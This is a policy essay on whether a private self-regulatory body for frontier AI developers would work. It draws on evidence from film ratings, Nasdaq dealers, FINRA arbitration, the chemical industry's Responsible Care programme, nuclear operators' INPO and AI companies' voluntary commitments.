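Closer supervision helps against both capture and the constitutional objection, but it sacrifices some of the speed that made a private body attractive. Frazier writes, "The constitutional cure threatens the underlying justification for this regulatory approach." In the abstract of his longer paper, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that government lacks the expertise to judge frontier models. He thinks supporters of self-regulation have not dealt with its repeated failures or its legal limits.

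Thomas's two articles show the trade-off. In April he wanted updated tests to take effect immediately, with time for the agency to object afterwards, as with FINRA's minor changes. In July he wrote that the supervisor must approve all new rules, because the law requires government approval before they take effect. He did not say whether a new benchmark would count as a new rule. If it did, every quarterly update of the kind Hassabis wanted would have to wait for government approval.

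Appeals can take much longer. The SEC took 11 years to reduce Frank Black's penalty and lift his lifetime ban, according to Pacific Legal Foundation. Such a wait would be ruinous for an AI developer that the SRO had wrongly blocked. If the SRO had been right and the model stayed on sale during the appeal, the public would face the danger throughout. Frazier suggests fixed deadlines for the agency's review, and rules set in advance on whether a model can stay in use, with temporary safeguards, during an appeal.

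Supervision also reopens the body to political influence. The president could not dismiss Thomas's board but would control the agency that approves its rules and budget and can veto new governors. Officials who wanted faster AI development could reject every strict rule without removing anyone. Thomas would restrict the supervisor's edits to certain subjects, require it to give reasons and let courts settle disputes. Those limits would slow down a supervisor trying to correct a captured SRO as well as a hostile one.

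A supervisor can satisfy the courts without doing much. Judge Howell relied on the SEC's legal authority to change FINRA's rules and decisions, but Thomas notes that the SEC rarely edits the rules of the bodies it oversees. A lawyer who represents brokers told Financial Planning that the SEC's review of penalties is "symbolic at best", because the SEC works from a record FINRA compiled. He has an interest in saying so, but the problem would be worse in AI if the supervisor had only the SRO's test results. To prevent capture, the agency needs enough staff and access to repeat some of the tests itself, which reduces the savings from using a private body.

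In response, Frazier would divide the work by how coercive it is. Private bodies would develop tests and carry out audits, while a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to fine a developer, demand its records or block a model. He would also have several private bodies instead of one, each supervised by an agency with expertise in its field. For instance, the federal cybersecurity agency would oversee the body that tests hacking ability, and the health department would oversee the one that tests biological risks. The Commerce Department's center would set common minimum standards so that developers could not seek out the most lenient examiner.

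This would suit a model built for a single purpose. A general-purpose frontier model can write code and answer questions about viruses, so its developer would need approval from several bodies. Those bodies would also all deal with the same few companies.

### A handful of members

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, supported a similar body for AI but warned that it might start with only a handful of members. If members shared the costs equally, each would pay 20 percent of the budget in a body of five, compared with about 0.03 percent in a body of 3,200. Five companies can also agree on what they want from a regulator far more easily than 3,200 can, as Olson's theory of small groups predicts.

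Expulsion would also be a less believable threat. When FINRA expels one broker, customers can choose from thousands of others. If an AI body barred one of five leading developers, millions of users and many government departments would lose a product they rely on, and the other four would gain a great deal of market power. A developer facing expulsion would know that officials had strong reasons to avoid this.

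Thomas expected the body to have about a dozen members, few enough for a public agency to watch every frontier developer closely, whereas Bernie Madoff could hide his fraud among thousands of brokers. The agency would also have only one set of rules to read, while SEC commissioners struggle to keep up with rule changes from many organisations. Close supervision is a good answer to the fear that members will secretly break the rules, but it does not stop them from openly agreeing on weak ones.

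Hoefer's remedies all rely on the state. Members would have no say over which companies the rules cover, federal officials would review serious penalties before they took effect, and the system would expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it. The expiry date would give the SRO a reason to do well, since its members would lose their part in writing the rules if Congress didn't renew the system, but they would also have five years to lobby for renewal.

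Hoefer would begin with voluntary membership, and points out that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983. Thomas thinks the president could start without Congress by using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust liability. The Commerce Department's center would approve the group's standards, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that met them. Compulsory membership would still need a new law. The White House's draft order for a public-private body had stalled by September, and the accord that followed created no supervisor. In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described federal AI policy as a set of workarounds and quick fixes.

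## Whether members are treated more leniently than outsiders

A self-regulator can judge its members' products more leniently than their rivals', or it can be lenient with the whole industry at the expense of customers and the public. It can do one without the other. For example, a ratings board could be strict about sex and violence in general but more lenient with the big studios' films. The best evidence on favouring members comes from film ratings. The evidence on leniency towards the whole industry comes mainly from stockbroking, where nearly every firm has to be a member, so there are few outsiders to compare members with.

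### Studios and independents

*Lost in Translation* was rated R and *Must Love Dogs* PG-13, though the sociologist Olav Sorenson considered them equally risqué, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?*. The article pointed out that *Must Love Dogs* came from Warner Brothers. The pair is a poor example of ratings favouring major studios, because Focus Features, which released *Lost in Translation*, already belonged to Universal, another major studio. Sorenson's other evidence was much stronger.

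Waguespack and Sorenson (2011), in *The Ratings Game*, studied 2,404 films and found that films from the association's members received milder ratings than films with similar content from independent distributors. To measure content independently of the ratings board, they used numerical scores from Kids-in-Mind, a website for parents that describes what is in each film.

Big-studio films on the border between PG-13 and R were 26 percent less likely to get an R than comparable independent films. If 50 of every 100 such independent films got an R, for example, only 37 of every 100 studio films would. Sorenson gave a larger figure in the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood's Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (2010), saying that a film with a moderate score of 12 "might be twice as likely" to get an R if an independent distributed it. The gap may well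 vary with content, so neither figure necessarily applies to all films.

Like association members, well-connected producers and directors got milder ratings for the same content, while directors who had made R-rated films before got stricter ones. Waguespack and Sorenson considered three explanations: the studios' power over the board, admiration for famous names, and typecasting. Independent distributors are at a disadvantage whichever is right, but only the first requires anyone to defer to the association's owners. Raters who admire a famous director, or who expect an R from someone known for R-rated films, could produce the other two patterns without considering membership.

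### Could the studios simply be better at this?

Studios might also get milder ratings because they know how to edit for them. Suppose a studio film and an independent film each use one of the harsher sexual swear words twice, which normally means an R. The studio cuts one use and gets a PG-13, while the independent film-maker keeps both and gets an R. Kids-in-Mind reviews films after any cuts, but its scores for these two would hardly differ. The study would therefore record a milder rating for similar content, although the raters had applied the same rule to both films.

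Whether this counts as favouritism depends on how the studio knew what to cut. If it learned from long experience, the board has done nothing wrong. But the board may give studios more precise advice than it gives independents, as film-makers complained in Kirby Dick's documentary. The Capital Research Center, an American think tank, reported that the board told Paramount exactly what to change in its *South Park* film to get an R. If independents don't get the same help, the studios have an unfair advantage even when the vote is fair.

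Skill at appeals explains much less. The Los Angeles Times' *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings* (2018) mentions two films that went from R to PG-13 on appeal, Clint Eastwood's *The 15:17 to Paris* and the comedy *The Hustle*. Over fifty years, film-makers overturned only about 0.6 percent of all ratings. At that rate, only about 14 of the 2,404 films in the study would have won an appeal. Appeals mostly involve films near the border between two ratings, so they could account for a little of the gap, but not most of it.

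The content scores are a weaker point. Two films with the same score can still differ in ways that parents may reasonably care about, such as tone or how long the camera stays on a wound. If independent films tended to be more disturbing in ways that the scores miss, some of the gap would reflect content. There seems to be no published replication with newer films or a different measure of content, so the finding depends heavily on one study and one website.

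The revenue an independent film loses because of a stricter rating is also hard to estimate. Films rated PG or PG-13 in the sample earned 76 percent more than those rated R, but bigger budgets explain part of that difference. Leenders and Eliashberg (2011), in *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings*, controlled for budgets, stars, genre and the number of screens in nine countries. Stricter ratings were associated with lower takings on the opening weekend but made no significant difference over a film's whole run. But these were mostly Hollywood films, with an average budget of $55 million. A small film that opens badly may not stay in cinemas long enough to recover.

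### Is the film board lenient overall?

The same cross-country study gives some evidence on the other kind of favour. Leenders and Eliashberg expected ratings boards with industry representatives to be more lenient, because a mild rating lets in more customers. They converted each country's ratings into the minimum age for watching a film without an adult, then averaged those ages for films released between 1996 and 2000.

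| Country | Industry involved in ratings? | Average minimum age |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | 14.1 |
| Australia | No | 13.0 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | 12.8 |
| Germany | Yes | 10.8 |
| Sweden | No | 10.6 |
| Hong Kong | No | 10.4 |
| Spain | No | 7.7 |
| Italy | No | 2.7 |
| France | Yes | 1.6 |

The United States, where the studios' association runs the ratings board, was the strictest of the nine countries. Age ratings averaged 9.8 years in the four countries with industry involvement and 8.9 in the five without it. Leenders and Eliashberg concluded that industry representation does not necessarily lead to milder ratings. Boards with experts in child development or psychology tended to be more lenient than boards of parents and other laypeople, and larger boards tended to be stricter.

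Nine countries are too few to separate these influences from national taste, and each country's average covers a different set of films. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that the American board is lenient toward the industry as a whole. Together with the study of distributors, it suggests that the board is strict by international standards but somewhat less strict with the studios that own it.

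### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). Dealers buy shares from investors at the bid price and sell them at the higher ask price. The spread, the difference between the best bid and the best ask, is a cost to investors and income for dealers. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found that for 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths.

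Suppose the best bid for a share is $20. If dealers use every eighth, one of them can offer to sell at $20⅛, which makes the spread 12.5 cents. If they all avoid odd eighths, the lowest price they can offer is $20¼, so the spread is at least 25 cents. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and sells them at the same quotes loses $125 in the first case and $250 in the second.

A single dealer could have narrowed the spread by quoting an odd eighth, which should have attracted customers, but almost none did. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading volume or other factors that usually affect spreads, which left open the possibility that dealers were tacitly colluding.

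Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began to use odd-eighth quotes, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*). Apple followed on the next trading day. In Apple and Microsoft, almost all the dealers changed together. The cost of dealing in Microsoft shares can't have halved overnight, so the old spread must have been wider than the dealers needed.

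Similar sudden changes occurred in other stocks. In a later study, *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, Christie and Schultz (1999) examined 67 stocks whose dealers started to use odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. The switch often took no more than a day and came with large changes in the spread.

Some economists thought spreads were wide for reasons other than collusion. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, pointed to preference trading, in which a broker sends orders to a chosen dealer whether or not that dealer is quoting the best price. Dealers then have little reason to narrow their spreads, because doing so wins them few extra orders. This could explain why spreads stayed wide, but it does not explain well why dealers all narrowed them on the same day.

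Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, tested the innocent explanations by following stocks that left Nasdaq for an exchange. If a stock was just expensive to deal in, its spread should have stayed wide after the move. Spreads fell at once for stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, but not for the others. Barclay was a consultant to the investors suing the dealers, so he was not neutral, but the test is sensible.

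To collude, dozens of dealers need a way to punish any dealer who undercuts the rest. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) argued that Nasdaq made this possible by showing the dealer's name beside each quote, so that others could harass a dealer who narrowed the spread or refuse to trade with it. When dealers could post quotes anonymously on newer electronic networks, they used the in-between prices more often, which fits this explanation.

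The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor and the dealers' own SRO, was responsible for policing the dealers. In August 1996, more than two years after the newspaper reports, the SEC (1996) announced that NASD had failed to enforce its own rules and federal securities law. The SEC's full report concluded that NASD had not properly investigated the dealers' pricing convention, and that the dealers had too much influence over its work. NASD accepted a formal censure without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's annual report, it agreed to spend an extra $100 million on regulation over five years instead of paying a fine. It also had to reform its board.

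NASD helped its members by leaving them alone. It did not set the spreads, and nobody needed to bribe or instruct it. The SEC was supervising NASD at the time and had held strong powers over it since 1975. Two finance professors exposed the wide spreads by studying public price quotes.

### Choosing the arbitrator

Customers who think their broker has cheated them usually can't sue, because nearly every brokerage contract requires arbitration, a private hearing whose result is binding. FINRA runs these hearings, and its procedure looks fair. A computer draws up a random list of arbitrators, normally ten for each seat. Since 2007, each side has been able to strike four names from a list of ten. Each side then ranks the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the case.

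The procedure works well only if both sides know whom to strike. Suppose the ten arbitrators on a list would award 10 percent, 20 percent, and so on up to 100 percent of the customer's claim. If both sides know this, the customer strikes the four stingiest and the firm strikes the four most generous. The two left would award 55 percent on average. But if the customer doesn't know and strikes four names at random, the firm still removes the four most generous. The other six would award 35 percent on average, and the firm can lower the expected award further by ranking the stingiest of them first.

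Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, found a milder version of this pattern in real cases. They studied 4,699 disputes between customers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019, in which the median claim was $240,000. They estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with the others, after allowing for the type of complaint, the product, the adviser's record, and the time and place. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the claim, or $33,600 less on the median claim.

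For 536 of the cases, the data also included the random lists of candidate arbitrators. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50 percent more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average ones. Everyone on a list was a candidate for the same case, so differences between cases can't easily explain this.

Two further results suggest that the firms win because they know more about the arbitrators. Customers who hired a lawyer from a specialist bar association got arbitrators whose typical awards were 8 percentage points higher than those of arbitrators who heard the cases of customers without a lawyer. The firms' advantage also fell by more than half after 2007, when FINRA limited how many arbitrators each side could strike. Before then, each side could strike as many as it liked, which helped the side that knew more about them.

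An arbitrator earns roughly $1,200 to $2,900 for an average case, and only if the parties choose them, so one who wants more work has a reason to avoid a reputation for generous awards. If all arbitrators respond to this incentive, awards fall across the whole pool, and even a well-informed customer can't avoid the effect by choosing carefully. Egan and colleagues couldn't observe this effect directly, so they built a model of arbitrators who care about both fairness and pay and fitted it to the data. In the model, choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60 percent of the gain comes from ending the firms' advantage in striking names from the list of candidates, and the rest from removing the arbitrators' reason to please firms.

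In the model, doubling arbitrators' pay would also hurt customers, cutting the average award by $45,000. Arbitrators would have more reason to want to be chosen, and firms would still be better than customers at spotting which ones are generous. These dollar figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the finding about who gets chosen comes directly from the lists.

As far as the study shows, nobody at FINRA picks arbitrators to please brokers, and an outside auditor, Ernst & Young, verified that the lists are random. Firms are favoured because they go through arbitration repeatedly, while most customers do it once.

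### Which kind an AI body would show

In all three cases the regulated firms did better than they should have, but not always at the expense of competitors. Independent distributors lost out to the big studios they competed with, while investors lost out to brokers and dealers, who were not their competitors. This is partly because the film board rates many films from companies outside the MPA, whereas a broker rarely has a rival outside FINRA.

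As its planners described it in September, SAFA would look much more like the film board, because its founders are among the largest developers and competitors outside SAFA might later need its approval. Favouring members is therefore the more likely problem at the start, and it could happen without bad faith. The founders' engineers would know the testers and might have helped write the tests, so, like a studio with a well-informed editor, they would have a good idea of what a successful submission looks like.

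The founders would also help decide which models count as frontier models, a power that no film studio has over its rivals. Suppose a founder's model scores 80 on a test of hacking ability and a rival's scores 60. A threshold of 50 makes the rival pay for a full evaluation, while a threshold of 70 spares it the cost but might also deny it a certificate that banks and government departments want to see. Neither threshold is unfair in itself. It would be more suspicious if the threshold moved whenever a particular competitor approached it, or if it relied on a feature that the founders' models happened to lack.

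AI tests produce scores, which leaves less room for favouritism than a vote among parents. But someone still has to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, or whether an update has changed a model so much that it needs retesting. These decisions would be the AI equivalent of rating borderline films, where the studios' advantage showed up.

The regulator is more likely to favour the industry as a whole on questions where all developers want the same thing, such as how long they can keep an incident private or whether the rules cover models they use only internally. This favouritism would matter more if Congress made membership compulsory, because few outsiders would be left to complain. Companies like Cohere have a commercial reason to expose a rule that favours their rivals, but nobody has a comparable reason to expose a rule that suits every developer, and the people it harms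 may not know it exists.

### What outsiders would need to see

To detect favour to members, researchers would need a measure of how dangerous each model is, made independently of the standards body, just as Kids-in-Mind scored films independently of the film board. They would also need the body's decisions on both members' and outsiders' models, including the first result, the advice the body gave and the changes the developer made before the model passed. Without the first results, they could not tell whether a model passed because the examiner was biased or because the developer was well advised. CARA does not publish films' first ratings, which is one reason the editing explanation is still open.

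Even with complete records, AI researchers would have far fewer cases than film researchers, so a difference due to chance could look like serious favouritism. Suppose a body tests 20 models from members and 20 equally dangerous ones from outsiders, and 8 of the members' models fail compared with 12 of the outsiders'. If every model had an even chance of failing, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear by luck more than a quarter of the time.

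With so few models, a direct test would be more useful than statistics. The body could give a sample of submissions to a second team of examiners who don't know which company made them, and publish how often the two teams disagree and which companies benefit. Specialists may sometimes recognise a model from its style, but hiding its developer would still be easier than hiding the director of a famous film.

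To tell whether the body favours the industry, researchers would need a standard from outside it, because a body that was too lenient with everyone would treat members and outsiders alike. They could compare its verdicts with repeat tests by a government laboratory, or with the incidents that models cause after release. If outside evaluators do the testing, researchers would also need to know which evaluators were available for each model, who chose among them and what each one found. Egan and colleagues could measure which arbitrators were generous only because FINRA publishes its arbitration awards with the arbitrators' names.

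Some of this information would be dangerous to publish in full, such as the questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge. But researchers looking for favouritism would need only the scores, the decisions and the names of the developers and evaluators.

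## Whether membership changes what firms do

A self-regulator can treat members and outsiders alike and still achieve nothing if its members behave as they would have without it. Members' records alone aren't enough to tell whether membership changes behaviour, because careful companies may be the most likely to join. Companies with bad records may also join to improve their image, which can make a useful programme look harmful.

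Economists have studied this problem closely in the American chemical industry, where large plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government every year since 1987.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox's 2000 study *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Careful companies therefore had the same motive to police their rivals that AI developers now cite.

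In 1989 the chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 practices. They specified which programmes and specialists companies should have, but not how much companies should cut pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a factory or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so.

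A programme like this may attract the wrong companies, a problem that economists call adverse selection. Suppose membership costs $2 million a year. A heavy polluter that fears lawsuits and protests gains $5 million from good publicity, while a clean company gains only $1 million. The polluter joins and the clean company stays out. If the association expelled members that failed to clean up, and cleaning up cost the polluter $10 million, joining would no longer pay. Customers would also start to see membership as a sign that a company is clean, so clean companies would have more reason to join.

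King and Lenox tested this with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and type. Firms that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to be members. So were large firms and those with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

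In the main results, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox then compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms. The gap was no longer statistically significant, but this method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

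The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, it helped to reduce emissions from non-members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that firms choose to join. They looked for things that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant being studied, such as conditions at the company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would cost Dow less, and its membership would also cover its plant in Louisiana. Events in New Jersey shouldn't directly change pollution in Louisiana,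 so any difference between the Louisiana plant and similar plants outside the programme is more likely to come from membership. However, Dow might use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant as well, which would make the programme look better than it was.

Using data up to 2001 on 3,278 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent non-member plants. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the difference amounts to about four years of progress. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study with fewer plants, found no average difference in most of its tests and increases of 7 to 9 percent in a few. None of these studies found that members cut pollution faster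 than similar non-member firms.

### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The same two economists got a much more favourable result when they studied accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of a serious accident at members' plants by 69.3 percent. They counted an accident as serious if it killed at least one worker or put three in hospital.

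Members' plants actually had more accidents than other plants. The benefit appears only after an adjustment for the kind of company that joined. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the results, gave the figures behind it:

| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 |
| Members, actual | 1.59 |
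| Members, as the model predicts with the programme | 1.32 |
| Members, as the model predicts without the programme | 4.31 |

To make the adjustment, they used the share of a company's toxic emissions that the Clean Air Act already required it to cut. A company with a large share had to clean up anyway, so it could join Responsible Care and get the publicity at little extra cost. They argued that this share had no direct effect on accidents, since a chimney filter doesn't prevent workers' falls or tank explosions.

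The 69 percent figure implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as plants outside it. That is possible, because members were larger and handled more dangerous chemicals, but it is a large difference to infer from one statistical adjustment. The estimate is also statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and the effect on fatal accidents alone was not significant. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched each member's plant with similar plants outside the programme, they found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. Relative to members' actual accident rate, that is a cut of a little under a third, which is easier to believe and would still be a substantial benefit.

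Finger and Gamper-Rabindran pointed to costs to explain why a programme might prevent accidents but not pollution. An explosion destroys a company's equipment, injures its workers and raises its insurance premiums. Managers can often prevent one by paying closer attention, and Responsible Care gave them reasons to do so. Chief executives had to sign the safety reports, and leading firms used regional meetings to press slower ones to adopt the codes. Cutting pollution, however, usually takes expensive new equipment, and a company that releases a chemical legally saves little by releasing less of it.

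If this explanation is right, an AI standards body would help most with failures that hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of a model or an agent that deletes a customer's files. It would help less with misuse that harms strangers, because a voluntary body can more easily remind companies of their own interests than change those interests.

Membership also brought a benefit that did not depend on results. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned government inspections (those not triggered by a plant's current performance), and possibly more lenient ones. Regulators seem to have treated membership as a sign of good behaviour when, at least on pollution, it was not one.

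After the early findings, an industry spokesman told the Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, an early version of a study on the change. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), compared accidents at 1,136 plants owned by members and non-members before and after the requirement and found no statistically significant effect.

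This suggests that outside auditors may not be enough to fix a weak programme. Certification may have added little because members had already prevented the accidents that were easiest to prevent. The auditors may also have checked the wrong thing. The association's earlier, optional inspections confirmed that a company had a written plan for a chemical spill in transit, but did not evaluate whether the plan worked.

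### Programmes that expel members

Chemical distributors, who store and deliver what the manufacturers make, started a much tougher programme in 1991. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, compared it with Responsible Care and with programmes for the forestry and textile industries. The distributors' association made outside inspection compulsory. It expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside checker, and later nine more that refused on-site inspections, but it kept their names secret.

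The distributors had practical reasons to accept strict inspection and were no more public-spirited than the manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their chemicals, and distributors were tired of being audited separately by every supplier. A single strict inspection that all the manufacturers would accept saved them trouble. A distributor that failed could lose its suppliers, a more serious loss than its membership. Nash concluded that environmental codes might work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners.

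A study of 16 medium-sized chemical companies, which Nash summarised, shows the same difference within Responsible Care. Some companies changed almost nothing inside their own plants except the paperwork, while others reorganised how they managed safety. But all 16 had begun auditing the firms that transported their chemicals.

In 2003 Nash and Michael Lenox examined which firms joined the four programmes. They concluded that programmes without a credible threat of expulsion were more likely to attract heavy polluters. This fits the theory of adverse selection, but four programmes are a small sample, and the industries differed in many other ways. The study also looked at who joins, not at whether membership changes what firms do. When Nash wrote, nobody had measured whether the distributors' stricter programme made its members cleaner.

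Large corporate customers could fill the manufacturers' role in AI, as cinemas do for film ratings. They would have less power over SAFA's three founders, because few customers can easily do without all of them.

### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

The best-known success in industry self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote about INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

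INPO sends teams to each plant to watch people at work. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like and how the staff of a badly run one might hide problems. INPO then gives the plant a grade, which it keeps from the public. In Rees's account, the most effective part of the system was a private meeting at which INPO's president read the grades aloud to the chief executives. A chief executive whose plant did badly had to listen in front of the people whose opinion mattered most to him. Grades also affected what a company paid for insurance from an insurer that the operators jointly owned.

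Embarrassment was not always enough to change how a company ran its plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO's criticism had little effect until the government intervened. INPO had known for years that the plant was badly run and had repeatedly told its owner, Philadelphia Electric, but the company did little. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company's directors that senior management was at fault, not just the operators, and the company's top executives left.

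INPO has sometimes called on that power deliberately. King and Lenox note that INPO twice showed the commission its confidential assessment of a plant. The commission then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that ignored INPO knew that the commission might inspect its plant next and could close it.

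American nuclear plants became much more reliable in the years after INPO's founding, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. Every operator joined at about the same time, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger gave this as a reason for studying the chemical industry instead. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had strong reasons to learn from the accident with or without INPO. Rees describes in detail how the system worked and how some executives changed course under pressure, which makes INPO's influence plausible but doesn't measure it.

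Frontier AI developers, like nuclear companies in the 1980s, are few enough to meet in one room, which is encouraging. But the nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in protected local markets. A company that shared its safety methods did not lose customers to the one that learned from them, and state regulators usually let it charge customers for improvements. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so inspectors on loan from a rival would see trade secrets. SAFA, as reported in September, also has no equivalent of the commission.

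### Ratings at the cinema door

Film and game ratings offer a simpler test of behaviour, because anyone can check whether a cinema or shop follows them. From 2000, the Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to try to buy tickets for R-rated films and copies of games rated M, meant for people 17 and over. In the first tests, 46 percent got into the film and 85 percent bought the game. In the tests it published in 2013, those figures were down to 24 and 13 percent.

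Cinemas and game shops changed their practices although no law required it. The tests cannot show that the ratings bodies caused the change, because Congress was threatening legislation when the tests began, and the commission kept checking and published the results. A manager who knew that a 14-year-old customer might be a government tester had a reason to ask for identification regardless of the trade association's rules. The tests are still good evidence that businesses can come to follow private rules when an outsider measures compliance repeatedly and in the same way.

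But they measured only whether staff enforced the label, and the standards behind it may have loosened. In *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (2013), the psychologist Brad Bushman and colleagues examined top-selling films going back to 1950 and found that gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, the year after the rating began. By about 2009, popular PG-13 films contained as much violence as R-rated ones, or more. A cinema could therefore enforce the R rating perfectly and still admit unaccompanied 14-year-olds to PG-13 films with just as much shooting.

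Counts of violent scenes miss some of what parents care about. A bloodless gunfight in a superhero film may trouble them less than a single realistic killing. The ratings board is supposed to follow parents' views as they change, but in doing so it can change its standards substantially without announcing it, especially if the films it has already rated help shape those views. Statistics on how well theaters enforce ratings at the door would not show this change.

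### AI companies and their own promises

AI companies have made two main sets of collective promises, to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Researchers have studied the details of these promises, how they changed and how far the companies kept them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the 16 companies that signed the commitments. The team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

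The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple, which had signed a year later than most, scored 13. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection, so a company with excellent but secret security would get the same score as one with none.

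The six members of the Frontier Model Forum were the six highest scorers, averaging 74.4 percent against 40.7 percent for the other companies. The study did not compare companies before and after they joined, so it cannot give supporters of SAFA the evidence they need that membership improves conduct. The Forum's founders were already the leading developers, with large safety teams and a long habit of publishing research. Meta and Amazon had belonged for only seven months when the study stopped collecting evidence. The commitments also suited frontier developers better than companies such as Salesforce, whose main business is not building such models. A small part of the gap comes from the scoring itself, because companies earned the point for sharing information about risks largely by belonging to the Forum.

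At Seoul, companies promised to publish their safety frameworks. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The following month, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

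These scores measure only what the companies promised on paper, not whether they kept the promises. They are low partly because the standard is high. Aviation has had decades to work out its methods, and a new industry would do badly against it even with good intentions. But much of the vagueness seems avoidable. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, and most did not make clear who would make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let them all loosen their standards together.

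A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had already written down on each point would score 54 percent, which is the study's most useful figure for judging SAFA. A standards body could therefore triple the median score by holding every member to what some member already promises. Responsible Care is a reason to doubt that this would happen without penalties, since it too spread good practices through meetings and written codes.

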